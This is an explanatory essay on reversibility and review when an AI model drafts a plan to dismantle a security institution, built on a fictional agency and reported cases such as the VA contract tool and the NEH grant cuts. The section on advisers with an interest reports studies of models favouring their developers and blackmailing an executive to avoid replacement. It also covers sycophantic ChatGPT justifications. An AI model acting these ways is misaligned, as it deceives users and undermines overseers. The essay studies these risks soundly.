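# Sequencing and Reversibility When an AI Advises Dismantling Security Institutions After a Crisis

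## The decision and what has to be weighed

A security institution is a body that holds coercive or protective power for a state, such as an army, a police force, an intelligence service or a surveillance system. A crisis can discredit one, as when its officers join a coup, the regime it served falls, or the public finds out whom it has been watching. The government then has to decide whether to dismantle it. Dismantling means ending the institution or removing its powers, staff, records or equipment, even if another body takes over its work. Governments have faced this decision many times and sometimes made it in a hurry. In Iraq in 2003, the occupation authority dissolved the army about six weeks after the fall of Baghdad.

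A minister who describes the crisis to an AI model and asks for a quick plan can now have a dated schedule within minutes. The pressure to act is strong at that moment, and few people outside the institution know how it works. Some of the scheduled actions are easy to reverse, such as suspending a surveillance power, but a burned archive is gone whatever the government learns later. Whoever approves the plan is weighing the danger of leaving a disloyal institution in place against the loss of things the state may never recover.

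### An invented example: the Directorate of Internal Security

Take a fictional agency, the Directorate of Internal Security. It has 12,000 staff in 20 districts. It catches foreign spies and tracks armed groups, and for years it has also watched the government's critics. It has just taken part in a coup, which failed. The interior minister asks an AI model how to get rid of it, and the model returns a 30-day plan with seven steps:

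1. Suspend the Directorate's domestic surveillance powers.
2. Collect its weapons.
3. Dismiss all its officers.
4. Destroy its files.
5. Stop paying its informants.
6. Switch off its interception system, the equipment that captures calls and messages.
7. Repeal the law that founded it.

The agency, the coup and the plan are fictional, but each of the seven steps on the list is defensible. Officers who have just tried to overthrow a government should not keep their guns, and files on private citizens can be used for blackmail. A minister would struggle to publicly justify delaying any of the steps.

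Judging 12,000 people one by one within 30 days would mean 400 cases a day. Nobody could do that properly, so choosing the 30-day deadline more or less meant choosing to dismiss everyone. The list also treats suspending a power and destroying an archive as the same kind of step, but most of the difficulty lies in the difference between them.

### Functions, steps and the price of going back

A step is one separable action in a dismantling plan, so the minister does not have to accept or reject the whole plan. For example, she can collect the weapons today and leave the files locked in the basement.

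A function is a job the institution does, such as catching spies, as distinct from the organisation that does it. This is an old distinction in the study of policy termination, and the RAND paper *Public policy termination* treats ending a function and ending an organisation as separate acts. If the minister dissolves the Directorate, foreign spies will still be operating, and the work of catching them will stop unless another organisation takes it over. An organisation that takes over a function is called a successor body. Some functions should have no successor. South Korea's plan to break up its military counterintelligence command, announced in 2026, moved counterintelligence to a new headquarters but abolished the gathering of intelligence on military personnel, as Bahk (2026) reported in *Defense ministry to dismantle counterintelligence command*. The Directorate's surveillance of critics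 would also be a candidate for abolition.

Reversal cost is the money, time and lost capacity it takes to restore what a step removed. It can be very large even when the step took only a signature. After the failed coup of July 2016, the Turkish government dismissed 125,678 public employees by emergency decree, according to *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey’s post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021). Turkey's Constitutional Court is still ruling on dismissals over alleged links to the movement that the government blames for the coup. Its *Press Release concerning the Judgments on the Applicants’ Dismissal from Public Office* (2026) says that in late 2025 it found a violation of the right to respect for private life in one applicant's case and none in the cases of two others. *Top court lifts bar on damages claims by civil servants*, from the advocacy group Stockholm Center for Freedom,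 reports that the court also struck down a rule that stopped employees who had won their jobs back from claiming damages. The state may therefore now owe compensation on top of back pay, and neither payment restores the lost years of service.

An irreversible step is one that the decision-maker could not undo in the time that matters without unacceptable losses. A rich state could perhaps rebuild an interception system in two years, but that is no help if the next attack comes in two months. Switching the system off for good is irreversible for that state in those months, even though an engineer would call the system repairable.

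Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open. If the minister seals the Directorate's archive, she can still burn it next year, but she can't undo burning it. Part of the gain comes from learning something before making the irreversible choice, and economists call that part quasi-option value. Investigators might find in the files which officers planned the coup and which ones refused to join. The archive could also be worthless, but the reason for keeping it is that the minister cannot know until someone has looked.

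The government has to weigh all this against the harm done or opportunities lost by postponing a step, which are easy to underrate in a discussion of caution. Armed officers may try again. If the government waits in order to preserve evidence, officers with access to the archive may shred the pages that incriminate them. Political support for reform can fade within months. The harm also depends on the step, since waiting a week to collect weapons could be fatal, while waiting a week to repeal the founding law probably harms nobody.

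Governments do not always make the comparison. Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim* (2026) reports that the Pentagon shed 78,000 civilian employees in 2025, more than a tenth of that workforce. It also reports that a congressional watchdog found Pentagon leaders had done very little analysis of the effects before the cuts and planned none afterwards.

### Three fields that help

Several otherwise unrelated fields can help with the weighing. One is transitional justice, which covers everything a society does to come to terms with large-scale abuses in its past. The United Nations divides it into truth seeking, criminal justice, reparation and guarantees of non-recurrence, and places institutional reform and vetting under the last of these, according to *What is Transitional Justice for the United Nations?*, a guide from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC). Vetting means judging members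 of an institution one by one to decide who stays. The field offers decades of experience with real armies and secret police, and it also reveals a conflict within the Directorate plan. Dismissing officers and repealing the law serve non-recurrence, but destroying the files, which hold much of the evidence, undercuts truth seeking and prosecution.

Staged rollout is a practice from software engineering in which a team changes a small part of a system first and extends the change only if it meets conditions the team set in advance. Each condition is called a gate, and returning to the previous arrangement when a stage goes wrong is called a rollback. For the Directorate, this might mean closing two district offices before the other eighteen. The practice makes the team decide what would count as failure before anyone's reputation depends on the answer. It is less useful for a step that cannot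 be rolled back.

In AI safety research, an impact measure is a formula that penalises an AI agent for changing what can still be achieved, compared with a baseline state of affairs. One version, the subject of *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), is based on which situations remain reachable after an action. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes it as the average reduction in the number of reachable states relative to the baseline, so closing off many futures scores worse than closing off a few. Another version, attainable utility preservation, penalises actions that greatly alter the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. Researchers are still extending it, most recently in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). These formulas are designed for software agents, and a ministry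 has no countable list of possible futures, but one can still ask how many later choices each step removes, and compared with what.

### What the AI is doing

"An AI recommended it" can describe quite different arrangements, and the right safeguards depend on which one is in place.

In the sorting role, the AI receives a list of items and marks each one "keep" or "cut". GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* describes a tool at the US Department of Veterans Affairs that worked this way and flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". Its developer told ProPublica that he passed the list to other people, who decided what to cancel. A reviewer who suspects a sorting error can check that item, but the number of items makes this difficult in practice.

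In the planning role, the AI proposes the whole course of action, including the steps, their order and their deadlines, as the minister's AI does for the Directorate. Checking the plan line by line is no longer enough, since the worst mistake may be an omission. Each of the seven steps could be defensible and the plan could still leave the country with no one to catch spies on day 31. The Pentagon already uses AI to write mandatory reports to Congress, according to Fortune (2026), and asking it for a reorganisation plan would go only a little further.

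In the executing role, the AI carries out steps itself, using any systems it can reach. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) showed military interest in agents that act on their own, drawing on documents about US Army plans for hacking adversaries. Execution by software removes the interval between an order and its effect, during which a clerk might call to check that the minister meant it. Software could also carry out only some of the Directorate's steps. It could not collect 12,000 people's weapons, but it could delete digital files, stop informants' payments and shut down interception within the same minute, and at least the deletion could not be undone.

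### The limits of the record

There is no documented case in which an AI model proposed a plan to dismantle an army, a police force or an intelligence service and a government carried it out, so the evidence comes from two separate kinds of case. The well-documented uses of AI in cutting public bodies concern contracts and grants, such as the veterans' contracts above. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026) reports that officials also used ChatGPT in choosing roughly $100 million in humanities funding to cut, and that a judge blocked the terminations. In the dismantlings of armies and secret police, people drew up the plans. *South Korea's Defence Counterintelligence Command to disband after 49 years* (Hwang, 2026) reports that a special committee under the defence ministry drew up the South Korean plan. In Syria, after the Assad government fell,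 the transitional authorities ordered soldiers and police to hand in their weapons and military identification and pledge not to fight, in return for papers confirming their demobilisation, according to the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA).

The closest case to an AI advising the dismantling of a security institution after a crisis comes from Turkey. After the 2016 coup attempt, a naval unit under Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı scored officers with an Excel-based system known as the FETÖ-Meter. FETÖ is the government's name for the movement it blamed for the coup attempt. Turkut and Yıldız reconstruct the scoring from a card that a pro-government journalist published and Yaycı confirmed. Officers who scored below 1 were to be observed, those between 1 and 2 thoroughly investigated, those from 2 up to 3 suspended or dismissed, and those at 3 or above dismissed. Using or downloading the messaging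 application ByLock added 4 points, marrying after little or no engagement added 0.05, and high marks from superiors added up to 0.6.

The card also scored officers on their relatives. An officer could receive up to 2.5 points because a relative had lost a job by decree, and up to 2.4 because a relative had donated to an organisation that the government later closed. An officer who had done nothing could therefore receive 4.9 points, well past the threshold for dismissal.

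By contrast, Daily Sabah (2018), a pro-government newspaper, credited the FETÖ-Meter with finding infiltrators and said it had covered 810,000 people, counting serving and retired officers and their relatives. Yaycı called it a decision support program. Turkut and Yıldız hold that it was the basis for all 20,311 military dismissals since the coup attempt. That looks too strong, because dismissals began in July 2016 and Yaycı's unit started work only on 11 September. Their own interviews were with ten dismissed naval officers, all by then refugees or asylum seekers in Europe. Even on the harshest reading, the FETÖ-Meter was a points table in the sorting role. It ranked people for removal from an institution that continued to exist, and it contained no plan.

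A second near case is American and much less certain. In July 2025 six members of Congress asked the intelligence community's inspector general to look into press reports that a group under Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, wanted to use AI tools to scan intelligence staff's emails and chat logs for signs of disloyalty. In their letter (Office of Rep. Lofgren, 2025), the members ask whether the group had obtained any messages, so the letter is not evidence that it had, and the administration rejected the reports. The group's official ODNI page, *Director's Initiatives Group (DIG)*, also lists wider tasks, including assessments of the agencies' structure, resourcing and personnel, and a dismantling plan would cover similar subjects. Gabbard closed the group after less than a year, according to WDEF's *Gabbard ends intelligence reform task force after less than a year*.

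Other cases may exist but be unreported. Privacy International tried to learn how intelligence agencies use AI and found, in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, that they use it almost entirely in secret. Even an ordinary ministry might not know whether it has had such a case. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported from a freedom of information request that Britain's defence ministry keeps no central record of AI use in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the tools produce. An official there could paste a model's reorganisation plan into a submission, and the minister reading it might not know that a model wrote it.

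## Checking the AI's recommendation before acting on it

A minister who knows that a model wrote her plan still has to find out what text the model was given and what question it was asked. Two American cases from 2025 show how much can be wrong with both. Reporters obtained the code in one case, and a court made the government hand over its files in the other. The cases involved contracts and grants, which are far easier to restore than an intelligence service, but the officials worked much as the minister's officials would, with the same 30-day deadline.

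### The contract tool at Veterans Affairs

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to military veterans, had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, built a tool to sort them. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and interviewed Lavingia, and reported that he started on 17 March and finished a first version the next day, using AI to help write the code.

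The tool used a language model to process each contract twice, first to extract details such as the contract's value and then to decide whether the contract was "munchable". Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters, about 2,500 words, which in these contracts contained little more than summary information. The prompts exempted "direct patient care" but, according to ProPublica's analysis, did not explain what counted as "core medical/benefits" work, who was a "necessary consultant" or what made a price reasonable. They also did not define diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), although the model was supposed to flag work on it.

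The tool gave false values for many contracts, listing about 1,100 at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct figures were in public databases. It flagged internet service for VA offices because it was several steps removed from patients. Another contract paid for the upkeep of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model extracted nothing from that contract, with every field reading "not found", but still labeled it "munchable" on the assumption that the work was administrative.

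The ceiling lifts example should worry a minister most, because the model treated missing information as a reason to cut. A secret service's records would have many more gaps than a hospital's, since much of its paperwork is deliberately vague. A tool that worked the same way could mark the Directorate's most sensitive work as dispensable because nobody had written it down.

People also corrected the tool in only one direction. ProPublica found that the only clarifications responding to past errors covered cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. Each fix may be sensible on its own, but a tool that gets only this kind of fix will drift towards recommending more cuts.

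The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts. ProPublica matched at least two dozen of them to the AI's list, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. The department's press secretary said the decisions followed multiple reviews by VA employees, including contracting experts and senior staff. Lavingia, who left the decisions to others, told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He said staff later corrected the wrong values.

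That defence could well be true. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts and the department ended fewer than 600, so staff may have rejected many of the tool's verdicts. But employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, before the tool existed, one employee had only a few hours to justify keeping a service, and an internal email limited such justifications to 255 characters. Reviewers under similar limits would not catch many mistakes. The tool was clearly bad, but nobody outside the department can tell how many of its mistakes got past review. GIJN notes that Senate Democrats called for a federal investigation.

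### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The evidence is better for the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, archives and museum projects. In early April 2025 DOGE staff ended more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Grantees sued, and the fullest account is federal judge Colleen McMahon's ruling in the case, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

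NEH staff had already rated each grant made since January 2021 for its connection to DEI and a few other subjects that the new administration opposed. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Neither had worked in government or run a grant programme. Fox used ChatGPT to assess the grants that NEH staff had marked as having no connection. He pasted in each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt required a yes or no answer and an explanation in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither man read the grant applications.

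The question was so loose that almost anything could get a yes. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum's plan to display a full-size whale skeleton because the museum wanted the experience to be "inclusive", and an edition of the surviving laws of classical Rome because it would add to the understanding of Roman history and law. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE ended because of a DEI label. She suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred what Fox was looking for and supplied reasons to please him. That is plausible, but nobody tested it, for instance by asking whether each project had value unrelated to DEI. The words "at all" in the question could explain many of the answers on their own.

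The agency nominally had a human check, but its acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received the lists without being told that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare the grants whose explanations showed no link to DEI, and added that it was "your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff then sent the termination letters and typed McDonald's signature themselves. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. The government could not name a case in which Fox had read ChatGPT's explanation, disagreed with it and kept the grant.

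On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled the terminations unlawful on three grounds. They punished grantees for their viewpoints, which violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. They used characteristics such as race, sex and religion to pick out grants, which violates the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. And DOGE had no authority from Congress to choose or end NEH grants. None of these grounds makes it unlawful to use AI in a review, and officials who reached the same decisions with a keyword search would presumably have lost too. Fox had started with a keyword search, using terms such as "tribal" and "melting pot".

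The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this outright because officials had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. A minister in another country would face different law, but she would be unwise to rely on blaming the model.

The ruling may not be final. The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which still listed the case as ongoing in late August. Meanwhile, the government must withdraw the termination notices, though McMahon did not order it to pay the money. In November the Supreme Court declined to hear a similar dispute over research grants at the University of California, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to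 cut research grants*. That refusal sets no precedent, so the outcome of the NEH appeal remains open.

The plaintiffs also challenged the closing of NEH programmes and the cuts to its staff, the part of the litigation that bears directly on dismantling. McMahon dismissed those claims in July 2025, finding that the plaintiffs lacked standing and that the claims were unsuitable for a court to decide. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, appealed that August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. So far, scholars who lost grants have got a remedy, but people who depended on closed programmes have not. If the same holds for a security institution, a mistake in a recommendation to close a whole function has to be found before anyone acts on it.

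### What a reviewer catches

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other information shows it is wrong. We can work out its effect on the Directorate using invented numbers.

Suppose the Directorate has 400 functions, of which 40 are vital, and the AI wrongly marks 10% of the vital ones, or 4, as dispensable. If nobody reviews the list, the country loses all 4. A reviewer who judges each function before seeing the AI's verdict catches half of the mistakes, so the country loses 2. A reviewer who sees the verdict first catches a quarter, so the country loses 3. These rates are assumptions, and the real ones could be better or worse. In this example, the same reviewer saves one more vital function by judging each function before seeing the AI's verdict.

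Spot checks work poorly here. Suppose the AI also correctly marks 300 of the other 360 functions as dispensable. Its list of cuts then has 304 entries, of which 4 are mistakes, or 1 in 76. An official who checks 20 entries at random has about a 76% chance of finding no mistakes. She would then trust the rest of the list more, even though it still contains all 4.

There is good recent evidence that wrong advice from AI misleads even trained professionals. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with access to ChatGPT's recommendations. All of the doctors had taken a course on using AI. Half received sound recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9%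 on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measures the harm done by bad advice compared with sound advice, but doesn't show how the doctors would have done with no advice.

Reviewers can end up accepting more of an AI's mistakes when objecting takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman, Kern and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong were more likely to let wrong suggestions stand. A ministry that makes its reviewers write a page for every objection, and nothing for an approval, risks the same effect. The study also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

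The assumption about order also has some direct support. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards. This was true whether the AI was right or wrong, so reviewers who judge first will sometimes reject good advice. When a step is irreversible, that is usually a better mistake than accepting bad advice. The study was small, though, and reading an X-ray is a much narrower task than deciding whether a country needs a listening post.

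### Which way models lean

Knowing whether models tend to recommend action or caution would help the minister. The experiments' results differ, and the difference seems to depend on how the question is set up.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the answers of several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans to 22 moral dilemmas. When a dilemma set a moral rule against a better overall outcome, the models usually endorsed inaction over action, and this omission bias was stronger than in people. A second study with 474 people confirmed this. It also found that most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice flipped when the researchers reworded the question. People did not show that pattern. The same biases appeared in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.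 Comparisons of models with and without fine-tuning, the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, suggested that fine-tuning was the likely cause.

A model with this bias might answer "no" when the minister asks whether to dissolve the Directorate, and "no" again when she asks whether to keep it. If she asks only one of these questions, she will mistake an effect of the question's wording for a judgment about her country.

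Crisis simulations have produced much more aggressive behaviour. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and none ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when there was a deadline.

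Recommendations also vary by model. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), by Jensen, Reynolds, Atalan and colleagues, tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by international relations experts. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model tested gave significantly more escalatory recommendations than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often recommended less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

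These findings can be reconciled because the tasks differed. A person with a moral dilemma usually has the option of doing nothing, which the models often advised, while a war game requires a move every turn against an opponent who is also moving. The minister's request is closer to the war game, because she asked how to get rid of the Directorate within 30 days, not whether she should. That comparison is an inference, since none of these experiments dealt with dismantling an institution. Newer models have replaced most of the ones tested, so the minister would learn more from testing her own model than from any published average.

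Rewording a question can change an AI's advice more than the randomness in its answers does. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), asked five models for open-ended advice in a simulated military crisis. They set the models' randomness to zero and reworded the prompts without changing the meaning. For most of the models, this could change the advice more than turning the randomness back up did. A minister who regenerates an answer a few times and gets similar plans therefore also needs to check whether the plan changes when she rewords the question.

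### When the adviser has an interest

It is harder to assume that the AI's mistakes are accidents, as the discussion so far has done, when the institution on the list oversees AI systems or the company that makes them. Suppose the model the minister used recommends abolishing a Directorate unit that inspects AI models for security flaws and is investigating the model's developer.

The recommendation could still be right, since inspectors can be as corrupt or disloyal as anyone else. But the developer would gain from it and also controlled how the model was trained. That training could influence the recommendation without including any instruction about inspectors, because a model trained mostly on its developer's view of regulation might favor that view.

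Some evidence suggests that interests of this kind affect a model's output. In *DarkBench* (2025), Kran, Nguyen, Kundu and colleagues ran 660 prompts on models from five companies and found that some of the models favoured their own developers' products. A model may also act to protect its own position. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues placed 16 models in a fictional company and let some of them discover that an executive planned to replace them. Models from several developers resorted to blackmail, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs in one version of the test. The scenario was contrived and left the models few other options, so it is a poor guide to how often this would happen in a ministry. Neither study tested advice about abolishing a regulator.

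The other checks are less useful when the AI's developer has a conflict of interest. Accidental mistakes should differ somewhat between models, so a second opinion helps. But a mistake that comes from the developer's interest will appear in every run of its model. A rival company's model may not help much either, because most AI companies would benefit from weaker inspection of AI. Agreement among models is then poor evidence, so the minister needs people with no stake in the industry to make the judgment.

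She can still read what the model wrote, as she would read a submission from a company under investigation. Her staff can check any budget figure or failed inspection it cites, but she should give no weight to its conclusion. The model could also be biased in the opposite direction, because a developer anxious to look responsible might train it to defend every oversight body, including one that should be dismantled.

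The Directorate's officers will probably describe its functions themselves, and they would have every reason to call their work vital. If they learn which phrases make the model more likely to recommend keeping a function, they will use them. After Lavingia published his code, contractors with a similar incentive wrote to him to find out how to keep their contracts.

### What to demand before acting

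The minister should first ask for a list of the Directorate's functions, since the 30-day plan contains only steps. The Directorate cannot write this list alone, because the founding law, the budget and the other agencies that rely on its work will each reveal functions that its officers forgot or preferred not to mention. For each function, the list should name who uses the result and who would do the work the day after the Directorate closed. If nobody knows what a function is for, it should be marked "unknown" and never treated as dispensable.

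Checking 400 functions at half an hour each takes 200 hours, which five people can do in a week. They should judge all 400 without seeing the AI's verdicts, because a list of only its proposed cuts would reveal those verdicts. If a second group working separately also caught half of the mistakes the first group missed, the expected loss in the example would fall from 2 vital functions to 1. The second group would catch fewer if it shared the first group's blind spots. Collecting the weapons does not have to wait for these reviews.

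Each verdict needs its evidence attached: the documents the model read, in full or in part, the exact question, the definitions of its key terms, and the passage that supports the answer. A reviewer with such a record would have spotted the ceiling-lift mistake in seconds, because it would have been empty. The record must also be preserved. In the NEH case, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. It took a court order to obtain some 3,700 more, which showed how DOGE chose the grants.

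Then someone should write the strongest case for keeping each function that the plan would end. A model can write a first draft if this is a separate task with no hint of the earlier verdict, but a person who knows the work should finish it and have more than 255 characters to do so. Officers of the Directorate may be the only people who know enough, and their self-interest is no reason to exclude them as long as someone else checks their facts. The case also has to reach someone who can change the decision, unlike McDonald's reasonable objection, which went to people who had already made up their minds.

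Finally, the minister's staff should run the question many times, varying the wording and the model. They should ask separately which functions to end and which to keep, remove the deadline, and describe the Directorate without mentioning the coup. If the verdict on a function changes with the wording, it is unreliable, and people should decide that function from scratch. A verdict that stays the same deserves only somewhat more trust. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Five models could therefore agree that the country can do without one of the 4 vital functions, especially if all five relied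 on the same incomplete description of it.

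## Sorting the steps by how hard they are to undo

With a checked list of functions, the minister knows which parts of the Directorate's work the country needs, but not yet which of the seven steps would damage that work beyond repair. To find out, her staff need to list what each step removes and what it would take to restore it.

### Building the inventory

Most of what a security institution can lose falls under legal powers, people, skills, records, weapons, equipment, informant networks or public trust. For each step in the plan, the staff list which of these it would remove and which functions depend on them. Most steps remove more than their wording suggests. Dismissing all the officers, for example, also removes their skills, and an informant who has dealt with one handler for ten years may refuse to talk to a replacement.

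For each item the staff then answer four questions:

- How long would it take to restore?
- What would that cost?
- What share could the state get back at all?
- Who could block the restoration?

The last question matters because a minister who can order a step often can't undo it alone. Parliament may refuse to vote for the old powers, the finance ministry may refuse the money, and the officers may have found better jobs. The question is easy to forget because ministers tend to assume they can cancel a step they can order. The people who would have to rebuild should supply the estimates, as ranges. If nobody can estimate an item, the staff should treat it as hard to undo until someone has looked into it.

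The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after America's nuclear weapons, did something like this for a few kinds of job in early 2025, when the government offered federal employees pay in return for resigning. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, NNSA (2025) explained that it had obtained exemptions for 374 agents in its secure transport office, 122 nuclear engineers and managers working on naval reactors, and seven emergency team leaders. It said the jobs were critical to security and required long and rigorous training. The second reason is an estimate of how hard it would be to replace people who left.

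### Why legal form misleads

Steps with less legal weight are often harder to undo. A staffing order ranks far below the repeal of a founding law, but the team it disperses may never return, however parliament votes. A parliament that regrets the repeal can pass the same text again in a week if it has the votes.

A 2015 US law on sharing information about cyber threats expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it in November, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The revival was temporary, but it restored the whole text within weeks.

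The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal networks and critical infrastructure against hackers, has recovered much more slowly. In the year after President Trump returned to office, at least 998 employees, more than a third of its workforce, quit, lost their jobs or moved to other agencies, Cybersecurity Dive reported, citing an internal document. In January 2026 the acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, told Congress that "we have the staff that we need". Later that year a new acting director, Nick Andersen, was planning to hire 300 people to fill the gaps, according to Greig's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (2026).

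By September, some 250 prospective CISA hires were still waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) described them as replacements for core teams. In October, more than 18 months after the departures began, the agency set out a yearlong schedule for reviewing its own capabilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

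Some of what CISA lost does not appear in any statute or budget. CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* quotes an industry source who used to meet top officials regularly and now could not get a response. Many interviewees were anonymous, and several had worked for earlier administrations, so some exaggeration is likely, but Republicans in Congress were worried too. Other interviewees thought parts of the agency had needed cutting. Kate DiEmidio, a former CISA official, said election security had more people than other sectors that needed the help. An inventory of losses should therefore allow for some that nobody would want to reverse.

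Totals for a whole department can hide this kind of damage. CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) that the department's workforce shrank by only about 1% over roughly the same period.

### How the chance of recovery falls with time

NNSA's experience shows that dismissals can be easy to undo if they are reversed very quickly. On Thursday 13 February 2025 it dismissed probationary employees, and by late Friday night its acting director had withdrawn nearly all the dismissals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration tries to bring back fired nuclear weapons workers* (2025). Officials said hundreds had been dismissed, the Energy Department said fewer than 50, and NNSA counted 177 notices, 150 of which it had withdrawn.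 The counts may differ partly because some employees heard that they had lost their jobs but never received written notice. Some of them spoke to NPR for *Trump firings cause chaos at agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons* (2025).

All 150 were back at work eight days after the dismissals, but the agency had trouble reaching some of them because it had cut off their work email and had no personal contact details (*Nuclear agency struggles to contact fired employees*, Washington Examiner, 2025). Collecting phone numbers before closing accounts would have taken almost no effort. The damage to recruitment may last longer. One employee asked NPR why anybody would now want these jobs.

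A reversal after one day works mainly because nobody has had time to go anywhere. After that, people retire, take other jobs or, like some of Iraq's dismissed soldiers, join an armed group. If the same share of those still available goes each month, the number who could return follows a simple decay curve:

R(t) = R₀ × (1/2)^(t/h)

Here R₀ is the number of people at the start, t is the number of months since the dismissal, and h is the half-life, the time it takes for half of them to become unavailable.

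Suppose 40 operators run the Directorate's interception system, the system needs at least 25 of them, and the number who could return after being dismissed halves every six months. About 36 could return after one month, about 25 after four months, and only 10 after a year. The dismissal is therefore reversible for about four months. After that, revoking the order would not restore the system unless the minister also trained new operators.

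The half-life in that example is an assumption, but staff losses at a civilian agency provide real data for comparison. The Office for Civil Rights in the US Department of Education investigates discrimination complaints against schools. In March 2025 the department put 299 of its roughly 575 staff on paid leave, intending to dismiss them in June, but court orders delayed the dismissals, according to GAO's *Department of Education Office for Civil Rights*. About 260 remained by the time the department planned to bring them back under one of those orders, and 247 remained by 21 November, eight months after the leave began.

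A loss of 52 people in eight months implies a half-life of about 29 months. At that rate the Directorate would take nearly 20 months to fall from 40 operators to 25. But the civil rights staff were on full pay, which presumably persuaded many of them to wait, and officers without a salary would leave much faster. Skills would also decline faster than headcount, because the people with the best outside offers would probably leave first.

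GAO calculated that salaries and benefits for the staff on leave cost between $28.5 million and $38 million from March to mid-December, while they were forbidden to work. In early January 2026 the department withdrew the dismissals. GAO recommended that the department work out the full costs and savings anyway, but Kimberly Richey, head of the civil rights office, called the issue "moot", as Power 107 reported in *Unrealized Education Department cuts cost taxpayers up to $38 million*.

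That money was wasted as a way of running a civil rights office, but it kept most of the staff available to be recalled, at roughly $2,500 to $3,300 per person per week. The minister could do the same deliberately, and on a much smaller scale, by suspending the 40 operators on full pay while investigators find out which of them joined the coup.

### Rehiring after a year

According to GAO, nearly 378,000 employees left 22 large US agencies during 2025 and about 127,000 joined, which reduced the agencies' total workforce by more than 11%. GAO attributes the reductions to presidential directives, which agencies carried out through paid resignations, layoffs and limits on hiring. It does not attribute them to AI.

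By mid-2026 many agencies were recruiting again. The government advertised more than 104,000 jobs in the first five months of the year, up from about 68,900 in the last five months of 2025, according to NOTUS's *DOGE Is Officially Ending. Agencies Are Hiring Again*. But Don Kettl, a public policy scholar, told NOTUS that most agencies had replaced only a small percentage of the people they lost. The office that runs federal nutrition programmes had replaced 0.3% of the staff it lost.

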